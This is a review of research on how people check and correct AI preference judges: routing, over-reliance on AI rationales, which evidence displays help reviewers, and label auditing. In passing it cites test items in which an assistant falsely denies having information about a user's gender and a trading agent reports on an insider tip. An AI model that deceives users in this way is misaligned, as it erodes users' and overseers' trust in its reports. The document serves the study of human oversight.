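Shi and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people before they answered. In Top-N, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence in them, to discourage people from simply accepting its top answer. In iterative subtask delegation, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. It then combined everything into a final answer for the person to review.

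Overall accuracy changed little, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes:

| Human accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All items, Top-N | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All items, delegation | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong, Top-N | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini got wrong, delegation | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On items the AI got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Top-N and 11.5 with delegation. This makes people look better on average but less useful to a router. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items, and people with Top-N were right on 20.6% of those. That is only $0.347 \times 0.206 = 7.1\%$ of all items, down from 12.7%, so even a perfect router could reach only about 72% accuracy.

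One preference pair shows how this can happen. A user asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones. Both replies made the same four points, but Reply A ended with a question about a film the user had watched, while Reply B had a generic introduction and conclusion. The user and all three unassisted raters preferred A. Sonnet's rationale described the film question as out of place, and Gemini's subtasks treated it as an irrelevant reference. All six assisted raters chose B. Neither the raters nor the models had the earlier conversation, which might have explained the film question.

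Showing several candidates did not prevent this. When Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 16% of the time on preference pairs and 11% on deceptive messages. With delegation, Gemini usually left people little to do, and on the cultural questions it filled in 96% of the subtasks.

Help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, where unassisted people did badly. With Top-N, it lowered accuracy by 26 points on the web-search questions, probably in part because Sonnet could not search the web while helping. The study did not randomly assign people to the different kinds of help, and each kind used only one model, so the exact effects are uncertain. But the fall in useful corrections was large and occurred with both methods.

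### Pairs with no single right label

Routing assumes that there is a right label to find. Suppose 60% of users prefer the first of two poems, the AI picks the first, and a developer scores its label against one random user's choice. The AI will be "wrong" 40% of the time. If the reviewer is another random user, they will appear to correct the AI in $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ of cases and to replace a right label with a wrong one in $0.6 \times 0.4 = 24\%$. No router can tell these cases apart, because the poems are the same in all of them.

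Shi and colleagues' preference pairs look rather like this. Sonnet and the human committees both had accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing, and on 17% of the test pairs people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Some of those correct answers may reflect real insight. When the two replies were nearly identical, people were right in 42 of their disagreements with Sonnet and wrong in 25, while on the other pairs they were right in 28 and wrong in 75. But each pair's correct label was one user's choice, and another user might have chosen differently.

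In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why judges disagree on such pairs. They had 21 AI judges compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. Excluding two judges with a strong position bias, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the separate qualities. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over two home workout plans because they disagreed about which quality mattered more. All 19 found one plan more specific, and all 18 with a consistent opinion found the other more insightful.

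People showed the same pattern in a small test. On 21 pairs chosen mainly because AI judges disagreed about them, seven raters agreed with one another 57.6% of the time on which response was better and 92.8% of the time on its qualities. But some disagreements are about facts rather than taste. When AI judges chose different winners, they agreed only 64.2% of the time on which response was more factually accurate, and a reviewer could settle many of those factual disagreements by checking the facts.

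Judges may disagree about a label because one has made a mistake or because they weigh the same qualities differently, so disagreement alone is not enough to decide whether a person should check it. Asking judges about each quality separately would help a developer tell which is the cause. A person should check a calculation that the judges disagree about, but if the judges agree that one response is more detailed and the other clearer, one more opinion will not establish which response is better.

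Combining several people's ratings into one label hides their disagreements. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined AI judges of code summaries and similar texts, and found that scoring them against a pooled label often makes them appear to match or surpass people when the human raters disagree. A developer who relied on such a score might stop collecting human labels on the pairs where people's preferences differ.

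For subjective pairs, human labels may be more useful for learning how to weight each quality than for correcting individual verdicts. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's assessments of the separate qualities and learned new weights for them from reference labels. Average agreement with the reference labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. On the three data sets where they varied the number of labels, most of the improvement came from the first 128 to 256 labels.

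### Whose preferences to collect

If people weigh qualities differently, the developer also has to decide whose labels to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of dividing a limited budget. An AI model first predicts each person's preferences from a written profile. Its predictions are less accurate for some people than for others, so dividing the budget evenly could leave some people badly represented.

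Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), first estimates how wrong each prediction is. If the model gives a probability $\hat p$ that a person prefers the first response, and several stronger models give an average probability $\hat\mu$, the estimated error is

$$s = \hat\mu\,(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\,\hat p^2.$$

If the model predicts 0.9 and the stronger models' predictions average 0.3, the error is 0.57. If the model predicts 0.5, the error is 0.25 whatever the stronger models predict. WAPA can therefore pick out confident predictions that look wrong, which a rule based only on low confidence would miss.

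The value of asking person $i$ about a pair is then roughly proportional to

$$s \times w_i \times (U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the importance the developer gives that person, $U_i$ measures how accurately the current labels represent them, and $\rho$ controls how much extra attention badly represented people get. With $\rho = 1$, they get none. With $\rho = -5$, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone with $U_i = 0.7$ as for someone with $U_i = 0.9$. WAPA picks the most valuable question, updates that person's $U_i$, and repeats until the budget runs out.

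Ding and colleagues tested WAPA on simulated people from several regions, with human labels allowed for 20% of the pairs. For the African profiles, the labels' average accuracy score was 81.9 with no human labels, 85.5 with random selection, 86.8 when they chose the least certain predictions, and 90.4 with WAPA. They then doubled the weight of a chosen tenth of the people and set $\rho$ to −5. That group's score rose from 90.4 to 94.4, while the overall average fell by 0.1.

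Models trained on the WAPA labels recovered 75 to 86% of the difference between training on only AI labels and training on only true labels. Selecting the least certain predictions for people to check recovered 40 to 49%. The practical benefit was smaller than these percentages suggest, because WAPA beat the best competing method by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on the 100-point score.

The experiments also used simulated people, and every question returned their true preference, so asking could never do harm. In Shi and colleagues' data, the human committees were wrong on 37.5% of the items, and real annotators sometimes contradict themselves. To allow for these errors, WAPA would need an estimate of how reliable each person is. WAPA also leaves the developer to choose the weights. In these experiments, the researchers picked the favoured tenth at random.

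## What to show the person checking a label

A rationale can help a reviewer find a mistake in the judge's verdict, or it can persuade the reviewer to accept the mistake. Researchers call the second outcome over-reliance, meaning that a person accepts wrong AI output when they would have done better alone. The help that Shi and colleagues tested led people to correct fewer of the AI's mistakes, but other displays have helped people without this effect. The effect depends largely on whether people see the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdict or some combination.

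### Early tests of explanations

Long before language models judged preference pairs, people hoped that explanations would expose an AI system's errors. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explaining a recommendation could make people more likely to accept it even when it was wrong. Si and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models' explanations helped people check facts, except when the explanations were convincingly wrong. Passages from a web search did not cause this problem. Showing reasons for both sides reduced over-reliance, but people then rejected more good advice.

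In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. People did better with it than alone, but Shi and colleagues note that the combination did not outperform the model by itself. A review by Vaccaro and colleagues that year found that teams of people and AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, and that people found it harder to add anything when the AI was the better one.

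*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a way around this difficulty. The researchers first identified the items on which people were more accurate than the AI, then looked for a kind of help that would preserve that advantage.

### Sending the uncertain items to people

The task was to decide whether a sentence from an answer by Google's Gemini chatbot was accurate. A typical claim might be that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Trained fact-checkers had supplied the reference labels for the 1,918 sentences.

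The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned from them and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes among them 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, however, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human labels for those sentences and the AI's labels for the rest gains

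$$(0.713 - 0.605) \times 280 \approx 30 \text{ sentences}, \qquad \frac{30}{1918} \approx 1.6\%,$$

which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

The gain is small because the AI was confident about most sentences and usually right about them. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which may slightly overstate the gain. But the gain probably doesn't depend on the exact choice of 0.62, because the combination beat the AI at a range of thresholds below 0.74, and new ratings of the same sentences later gave similar best thresholds.

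### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

The 280 sentences were not well suited to AI help, since the AI was less accurate on them than the people it was helping. Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, with a separate group of about 72 people in each. One group worked without AI help. Eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output, and the last saw a debate, with the AI's reasoning for "accurate" in one column and for "inaccurate" in another.

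Only one display made people significantly more accurate than working alone. It showed the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. These are the results for individual raters:

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
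| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The paper does not report the 45%, but it follows from the other figures in its row, given that the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences. There were only two possible answers, so people who saw the AI's mistaken reasoning and verdict did worse than random guessing.

Of the 280 sentences, the AI was wrong on about 111 and right on 169. A typical person working alone would correct 68 of the mistakes and wrongly overturn 49 right answers. With search results and quotations, the same person would correct 71 and overturn 35. With the AI's reasoning and verdicts as well, they would overturn only 24 right answers but correct only 50 mistakes. Their total accuracy would still be higher than when working alone, but they would make about a quarter fewer of the corrections the developer hired them to make.

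The verdict seems to do the most harm when it is shown with other information. Showing it alone lowered people's accuracy on cases the AI got wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount. The drop became significant when either the confidence score or the evidence and reasoning was added. This is discouraging for judges that write rationales, because their output combines a verdict with reasoning.

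Quotations may be safer because an AI system can find the right page and then misread it, while a person who sees only the page might still read it correctly. The AI chose the quotations, so they aren't neutral, but the program guaranteed that each one appeared in the search results. People who saw the search results without the quotations did no better than people working alone, and spent the longest on each sentence.

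The debate had no measurable effect on accuracy. People who saw it were 64.9% accurate, slightly below the unassisted figure, but the difference could be due to chance. They had twice as much text to read as in the next longest display and may have ignored much of it. The AI also hadn't been trained to argue for both sides, so this was not a strong test of debate.

Neither warnings nor higher pay stopped people from relying too much on the AI. Every display carried a notice that the AI could be misleading, and a tutorial told people to be critical of it. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of people who were right at least 80% of the time. People working alone were then right more often on cases the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much.

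It is unclear how much quotations help. One chart in the paper shows unassisted accuracy as 69.3% instead of 67.3%, which would reduce the gain from six points to four.

### When reviewers get better

Jain and colleagues tested the quotation display again with 264 people, collecting more ratings per sentence so that they could take a majority vote on each. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's labels on the remaining sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help.

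Part of that two-point gain may come from practice. The new experiment was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds, while the unassisted ratings came from the first round. In a third round, individuals from the same pool working alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining their unassisted majority votes with the AI's labels gave 90.3%, which is halfway from 89.3% to 91.3%.

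Quotations no longer made a significant difference for these more practised reviewers, and combined accuracy with quotations was 90.5%. The fullest display, which showed reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, and combined accuracy to 88.9%. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore make experienced ones less accurate, and a developer who tests it only at the start of a project could miss the change.

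### Reasons a reader can check

Explanations worked much better in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares people who saw only an AI's answer with people who also saw a language model's explanation. The AI was right on 60% of the questions.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
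|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Its answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Its answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Its answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. A bad step may also be easier to notice in writing. These figures compare several displays with one another, not with people working alone, so they don't show how many people the wrong answers misled in the first place.

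In the prism problem, anyone who does the division can see that a rationale is wrong if it gives 96 divided by 16 as 5. But a reader can't check by calculation that phosphorus feeds algae, so the reliability of an explanation of that claim depends on its sources.

An explanation can discourage people from reading sources, even when they are available. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide, for each of eight claims, whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. Everyone could open two evidence documents for each claim. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw only the verdict and its certainty restated.

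People accepted between 32% and 39% of the wrong verdicts, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. But 83% of the people without a real explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The explanations did no visible harm here, perhaps because the documents were one click away and half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Reviewers have less reason to open the documents when the judge is right nine times in ten, and even less when its explanation sounds complete.

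### When there is no right answer to find

Many preference labels depend on interpretation or taste, so nobody can look up whether an AI suggestion was wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied a task of this kind with 410 people. The main material was 200 quotations from group discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Annotators marked which of 20 themes each quotation contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of friends and family. Five people labeled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three applied it.

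Without suggestions, these majorities applied 40% of GPT-4's labels. When other annotators saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. Highlighting the suggested labels in advance had an especially strong effect on unanimity, raising the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people applied from 8% to 38%.

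People did not work faster with GPT-4's suggestions. They spent 54 seconds on each quotation without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, although the times with suggestions include answering one extra question about how useful they were. However, people felt more confident with the suggestions and said they understood the task better.

Some of the change may have been an improvement, because annotators had 20 themes to remember and a suggestion could remind them of one they had overlooked. But the suggestions also changed what the quotations appeared to show. Without help, annotators found only four quotations in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data, compared with 19 when they had GPT-4's suggestions.

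The assisted labels also made GPT-4 look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored how well its labels agreed with the human majority labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, but it scored 0.47 against the unassisted human labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. A developer who shows people a judge's verdicts and then tests the judge against their labels would overrate it in the same way.

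### The missing experiment on preference judges

None of these tasks is quite the one needed to settle whether a preference judge's rationale helps reviewers. A brief search found no experiment that randomly assigned reviewers to see the rationale or not, then counted how many of the judge's mistakes each group corrected. Zheng and colleagues came close in the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench. They showed GPT-4's judgments to people who had chosen differently, and some were willing to change their minds. This shows that the judgments could persuade people, but not that their new choices were correct.

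The closest evidence on correction comes from the preference pairs in Shi and colleagues' study. On the 412 test pairs, people were right 46.1% of the time without help, 50.2% with Sonnet's candidate answers and reasons, and 44.7% when Gemini had split the question into steps. Accuracy was so close to guessing that the test was unlikely to show a large benefit.

One pair of replies shows how an explanation can look like careful analysis and add very little. A user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. Reply A took up the specific point, while Reply B began with general reassurance. All three people who worked alone chose A, as the user had. Gemini then gave three other people smaller questions with its answers filled in, including that B was more empathetic and that B was better overall. These answers mostly restated Gemini's preference, and all three people chose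 B. One of them took almost six minutes, while nobody working alone had needed more than 80 seconds. The researchers picked this case because the effect was unusually large.

### Why the fact-checking result was better

The projects by Jain and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues mostly showed people different things, which may explain why help raised accuracy in one and reduced people's corrections in the other. The table gives the change in individual accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people working alone. It includes a third project, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which showed people the AI's two most likely answers.

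| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | about +15 | about −16 |
| Up to three answers with reasons (Shi and colleagues) | +10.7 | −12.6 |
| Smaller questions, mostly answered (Shi and colleagues) | +17.5 | −10.8 |
| Two answers with reasons (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3 |

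Jain and colleagues found that showing people reasoning and verdicts had an effect similar to the one Shi and colleagues found with candidate answers and reasons. The display that succeeded in Jain and colleagues' study showed quotations from the web. Shi and colleagues had no equivalent display because their AI helpers could not search the web.

In the last row, the 5.3-point gain on the AI's mistakes was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues gave help only on the questions that the AI was least sure about. People working alone got 28.4% of those right, so wrong suggestions could turn few correct answers into wrong ones. Most of the benefit still came from people adopting right suggestions, and they tended to focus on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

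The choice of which items to send to people also explains part of the difference. Jain and colleagues measured the effect of help on items with low confidence, using a confidence score that closely followed the AI's accuracy. Shi and colleagues gave people help on every item, including those where the AI was confidently wrong and its mistakes were presumably most persuasive. Their tasks also included spotting deception and guessing another person's preference, where the answer can't be looked up on the web.

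The fact-checking study provides stronger evidence about displays because it compared many of them on the same items with separate groups of people. But the tasks that Shi and colleagues used are closer to the variety of things a preference judge has to assess. Together, the two projects suggest that showing evidence is safer than showing conclusions, at least where evidence exists.

### Letting reviewers choose first

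The simplest precaution, as with drafted reasons, is to let reviewers choose between the two responses before they see anything from the judge. Jain and colleagues cite research that found that asking people for an initial decision can reduce over-reliance in other tasks. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this approach for AI oversight.

If the form stores a person's first choice as well as the final one, this also gives the developer a human preference label that the display hasn't influenced. In one case from Shi and colleagues, a trading agent told its manager that it had considered an insider tip. Three people working without AI help correctly judged the report honest. Three others, who saw Sonnet's arguments for both answers, called it deceptive, though with less confidence than the first group. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a router to send the item to a person, but only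 an unassisted person would have corrected Sonnet's answer.

Choosing first takes time and may make people stubborn. Someone who has picked Answer 2 to the prism problem could dismiss a correct remark about the division. The form should also keep the first choice on screen to guard against choice blindness.

### Evidence before the verdict

After the first choice, the reviewer could see the judge's evidence without its conclusion. For two answers that disagree about a date, the evidence might be a quotation from a reliable source. For the advertisements in the study of rationale consistency, it could be each slogan's character count, with the product's name highlighted wherever it appears. For the prism, it would be the line of each answer that contains the calculation.

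A judge's rationale usually names the winner, and words such as "thorough" or "confusing" reveal the preference even if a program deletes the verdict. To show the checker only factual claims with their sources, a developer would have to extract the claims from the rationale, link each one to a passage and leave out the praise. This would discard much of the explanation that was supposed to make a generative judge's labels easy to supervise.

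For matters of taste, such as which of two poems is more moving, it is probably better to show nothing from the judge, because the label is supposed to record a person's own preference and the judge's suggestions can replace that preference.

### Checklists and arguments for both sides

Splitting a rationale into separate claims works best when someone has decided in advance what needs checking. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool for reviewing debt cases in which a court may rule without hearing from the debtor. The tool goes through the legal requirements one at a time and cites the documents for each. Reviewers who used it made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and worked 24% to 34% faster.

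In the legal tool, the law determines which facts a court must check, and a document can confirm a fact such as an address. Nobody had set the smaller questions about the two replies to the streaming complaint, so Gemini wrote them itself and could choose ones that favoured its own answer. A preference judge with a written rubric is closer to the legal tool, as long as each criterion refers to something a reviewer can find in the response.

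Showing people reasons for both sides, instead of a single rationale, has had mixed results. It did no measurable harm in the fact-checking debate, where the program selected the best available argument for each verdict, but it did not protect people from Sonnet's mistakes. In one case from Shi and colleagues, an assistant had assumed that a user was male and then denied having any information about the user's gender. Sonnet presented the denial as truthful and mentioned the earlier assumption only as something "one could argue". Two of three people accepted the stronger-sounding answer, which was wrong. Arguments for both sides are useful to a reviewer only if the AI makes a serious attempt at each.

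### Confidence, and the cost of disagreeing

A developer can use the judge's confidence to decide which labels people check without showing them the number. In the fact-checking experiment, adding the confidence score to the AI's verdict increased over-reliance, even though the score on those 280 sentences was never above 62%. In the LSAT experiment, by contrast, people who saw probabilities followed the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Hiding the score is not enough by itself to prevent over-reliance, since the people Shi and colleagues studied deferred to Sonnet without seeing a score.

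Help can distort the reviewer's confidence too. People who had worked through Gemini's smaller questions were more confident in their answers, so a router that compared their confidence with the AI's chose their answers more often. The combined answers were half a point less accurate than with unassisted people, though that difference could be due to chance.

The form can discourage corrections. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checking AI-suggested labels let more errors stand when they had to supply the right label for each one they rejected. When the label only picks the better of two responses, rejecting it already supplies the other label, so there is no separate correction to enter. But requiring a written reason only from reviewers who overturn the judge would create the same incentive to agree. A developer who wants those reasons could ask for them on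 a random sample of labels, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the judge.

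## Using corrections and measuring label quality

A reviewer who disagrees with the judge can change a verdict, a reason or a criterion. Changing the verdict affects one label, changing the reason affects none directly, and changing a criterion can affect thousands.

### What each correction changes

If reviewers fix 200 of the 10,000 mistakes in a set of 100,000 labels, the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.8%. This does little for a chatbot trained on the whole set, so corrected verdicts are more useful if developers also retrain the judge on them. For example, if the old label for the prism problem had wrongly favoured Answer 2, Con-J's method would have rewarded the two sampled judgments that picked Answer 2 and penalised the five that picked Answer 1, and correcting the label would reverse those rewards and penalties.

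A corrected rationale matters only if training rewards the rationale itself, as RationaleRM and similar methods do. Those methods used rationales that people wrote from scratch, not ones that a reviewer had corrected. One untested option is to train the judge by DPO to prefer the corrected rationale over the original, with the same verdict in both so that the verdict doesn't help distinguish them.

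Changing the weight of one criterion can reverse a verdict. The made-up prism rubric gives 3 points for the correct height, 1 for stating the formula and 1 for brevity. If a developer raises the weight of brevity to 4, Answer 1 scores 4/8 and Answer 2, which has the wrong height, wins with 5/8. The same change could reverse verdicts on many pairs that nobody has read. A sensible precaution is to run the judge on a few hundred old pairs under both versions of the rubric and have people read the pairs where the verdict changes. Labels from before the change also need to be redone, or the training data will mix two standards.

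### Steering millions of AI labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Skywork AI, July 2025) shows how a fairly small number of human checks can influence a very large set of labels. The researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to work out which existing labels to trust.

| Set | Pairs | Who checked the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 80,000 | People and language models |
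| Stage 1 | Under 1 million | People (fewer than 500,000) and language models |
| Stage 2 | About 39 million | Language models and reward models |
| Kept at the end | 26 million | |
| Discarded | 14 million | |

The number of human checks was probably well below 500,000. A team of fewer than 20 annotators completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 pairs in total.

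Language models first wrote five notes on each pair: the type of task, how objective the choice was, how controversial it was, what a good response needed, and a guideline for judging that pair. Annotators corrected these notes and then chose the better response. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they could not let a model make the decision. Editing the notes is the closest the project came to correcting reasons, though the notes are not a judge's rationale.

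The human-verified pairs then influenced other labels in two ways. The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-verified ones, and searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those it found difficult. If $p$ is the probability the reward model gave to the response people preferred, the number of similar pairs they retrieved was

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5.\end{cases}$$

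The researchers therefore added eight similar pairs for each mistake, but only one for a correct choice with $p = 0.9$. Several language models voted on the label for each new pair. Their instructions included up to eight similar human-verified pairs with the edited notes. If an annotator had added "check the division" to the guideline for the prism problem, that advice could have appeared in the instructions for labelling other arithmetic problems. The researchers repeated this cycle eight times.

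No people took part in the second stage. The researchers trained another reward model only on the human-verified pairs. They kept an existing label if it matched the output of this model and of either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

### What human checking added

In a one-cycle test, filtering the labels with language models alone raised the resulting reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model, and giving the language models similar human-verified examples added another 0.9 points.

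The difference grew over eight cycles. The researchers compared removing the labels that failed the checks with swapping those labels and putting the pairs back:

| Average score after eight cycles | Failed labels removed | Failed labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The original labels gave a score of 72.2. Swapping the labels that failed the checks raised the score by four points when humans guided the checks, but barely raised it when the checks were purely automatic, presumably because many of the labels that failed the automatic checks had been right.

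In another test, human checking helped most when annotators could look things up. The same annotators worked on three similar sets of pairs. The starting model scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. Adding the AI-written notes raised it to 72.1, and also adding search engines and language models raised it to 74.2. The three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the smallest gain may be due to chance.

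The researchers also had people check a random sample of the second stage's decisions. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it swapped. If the 86% agreement rate holds across the 26 million pairs in the final set, people would disagree with more than three million of the labels.

Language models with human-verified examples matched the human-verified labels on 93% of objective pairs, while people without AI tools matched them on 81%. This comparison is less informative because annotators had used language models to produce those labels, which favours methods that use similar help.

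An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the final data averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. This is strong evidence that corrections can improve many more labels than the ones people read. It is weaker evidence for matters of taste, because annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide on. They also had to follow the guideline for each pair, and the researchers acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences.

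### Criteria that change while people grade

People may not know their criteria until they have seen some responses. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, where nine practitioners tried EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of AI output. A language model suggests criteria, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen picks the version of each check that best matches those marks. The outputs in the study were lists of well-known names that a model had extracted from tweets.

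Participants added criteria when they met new kinds of mistake and reinterpreted existing ones, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. Two participants first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, only to be consistent with earlier grades.

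People can also agree on a criterion but mean different things by it. All the participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the lists. One thought "#Nike" should not produce an entry at all, while another wanted the entry "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second person.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. Participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study could not test this. One participant suggested putting graded outputs into the judge's instructions as examples, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* later did something similar with its human-verified pairs. Its guideline for each pair also lets annotators adjust a standard to that pair. Neither feature prevents drift, because an annotator who becomes stricter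 in the sixth month will still produce examples that conflict with those from the first month.

A reviewer whose criteria have changed may overturn a verdict even though the judge applied the old criteria correctly. Developers should therefore store the criteria version with each label and have reviewers regrade some early pairs near the end of a project.

### When an overturned verdict is a correction

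Even with fixed criteria, a reviewer's disagreement is a correction only if the reviewer's opinion should count for more than the judge's. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they apply the developers' preferences to cases the developers have no time to judge. In the evidence role, they help to establish a fact, which may be about what a community thinks. In the authority role, they represent the public and have some right to decide how the system should behave.

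Coyne writes about people who label responses, but the roles apply just as well to people who review an AI judge:

| Role | Coyne's example | What an overturned verdict means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | A correction, if the developers would agree |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose right? | A reason to think the judge is wrong, especially if the reviewer has expertise |
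| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | One opinion to count with others |
| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election? | One vote in a decision the developers have agreed to respect |

The role also determines how developers should check the reviewers. Comparing the reviewers' labels with the developers' own suits the extension role. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, its 2022 model, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Agreement between reviewers is a reasonable test when they are looking for a fact. Neither test suits a group that is supposed to represent the public, because removing the people who disagree makes the group less representative. If 60% of people prefer one poem, Coyne thinks developers who want to learn the community's taste should keep that percentage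 instead of recording only the winner.

A single reviewer has no authority on this account. A group has authority only if it is random or representative and the developers have agreed to be bound by its decisions. Coyne warns that companies may claim to defer to independent annotators but overrule them in practice, which makes the companies look less responsible for the results than they are. A company would be doing much the same if it advertised human review and then dropped reviewers for overturning too many verdicts.

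One request can involve several roles. In a reply about medication, the dose is a matter of fact and the tone is the developer's choice. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate labels for each quality. These labels don't determine how much each quality should count, and Coyne accepts that developers also have to decide who settles that.

### Auditing labels at random

Corrections to routed labels are a poor measure of the whole set's quality, because routing selects labels that are more likely to be wrong. To measure overall quality, a developer needs a random sample that people label without seeing the judge's verdict or rationale. Hiding both is important because Schroeder and colleagues found that people who see AI labels tend to adopt them.

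The sample size depends on the expected disagreement rate $p$ and the margin of error $E$. For 95% confidence,

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{E^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.02^2} \approx 864.$$

About 860 pairs are enough to estimate a disagreement rate near 10% to within 2 points, whether the full set has 100,000 labels or 26 million. Estimating it to within 1 point takes four times as many pairs. A problem in one category can be missed if only the overall rate is measured. If mathematics makes up 5% of the data, an audit of 860 pairs will include only about 43 mathematics pairs, and the margin for that category will be about 9 points.

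A disagreement may be the reviewer's mistake. If the judge is wrong with probability $j$ and the reviewer with probability $e$, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on a two-way choice with probability

$$d = j(1-e) + e(1-j), \qquad\text{so}\qquad j = \frac{d-e}{1-2e}.$$

If a reviewer disagrees with the judge on 10% of pairs and is wrong 5% of the time, the judge's error rate is about 5.6%. Developers can estimate the reviewer's error rate, $e$, by including some pairs with known answers.

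### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

An audit can also correct conclusions drawn from AI labels. Suppose a judge compares a new chatbot with an old one on 100,000 prompts and prefers the new one 60% of the time. People then label a random sample of 500 such comparisons. On those 500, the judge prefers the new chatbot 61% of the time, and people prefer it 55% of the time. The judge therefore favours the new chatbot by about 6 points too much, and subtracting those from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 54%.

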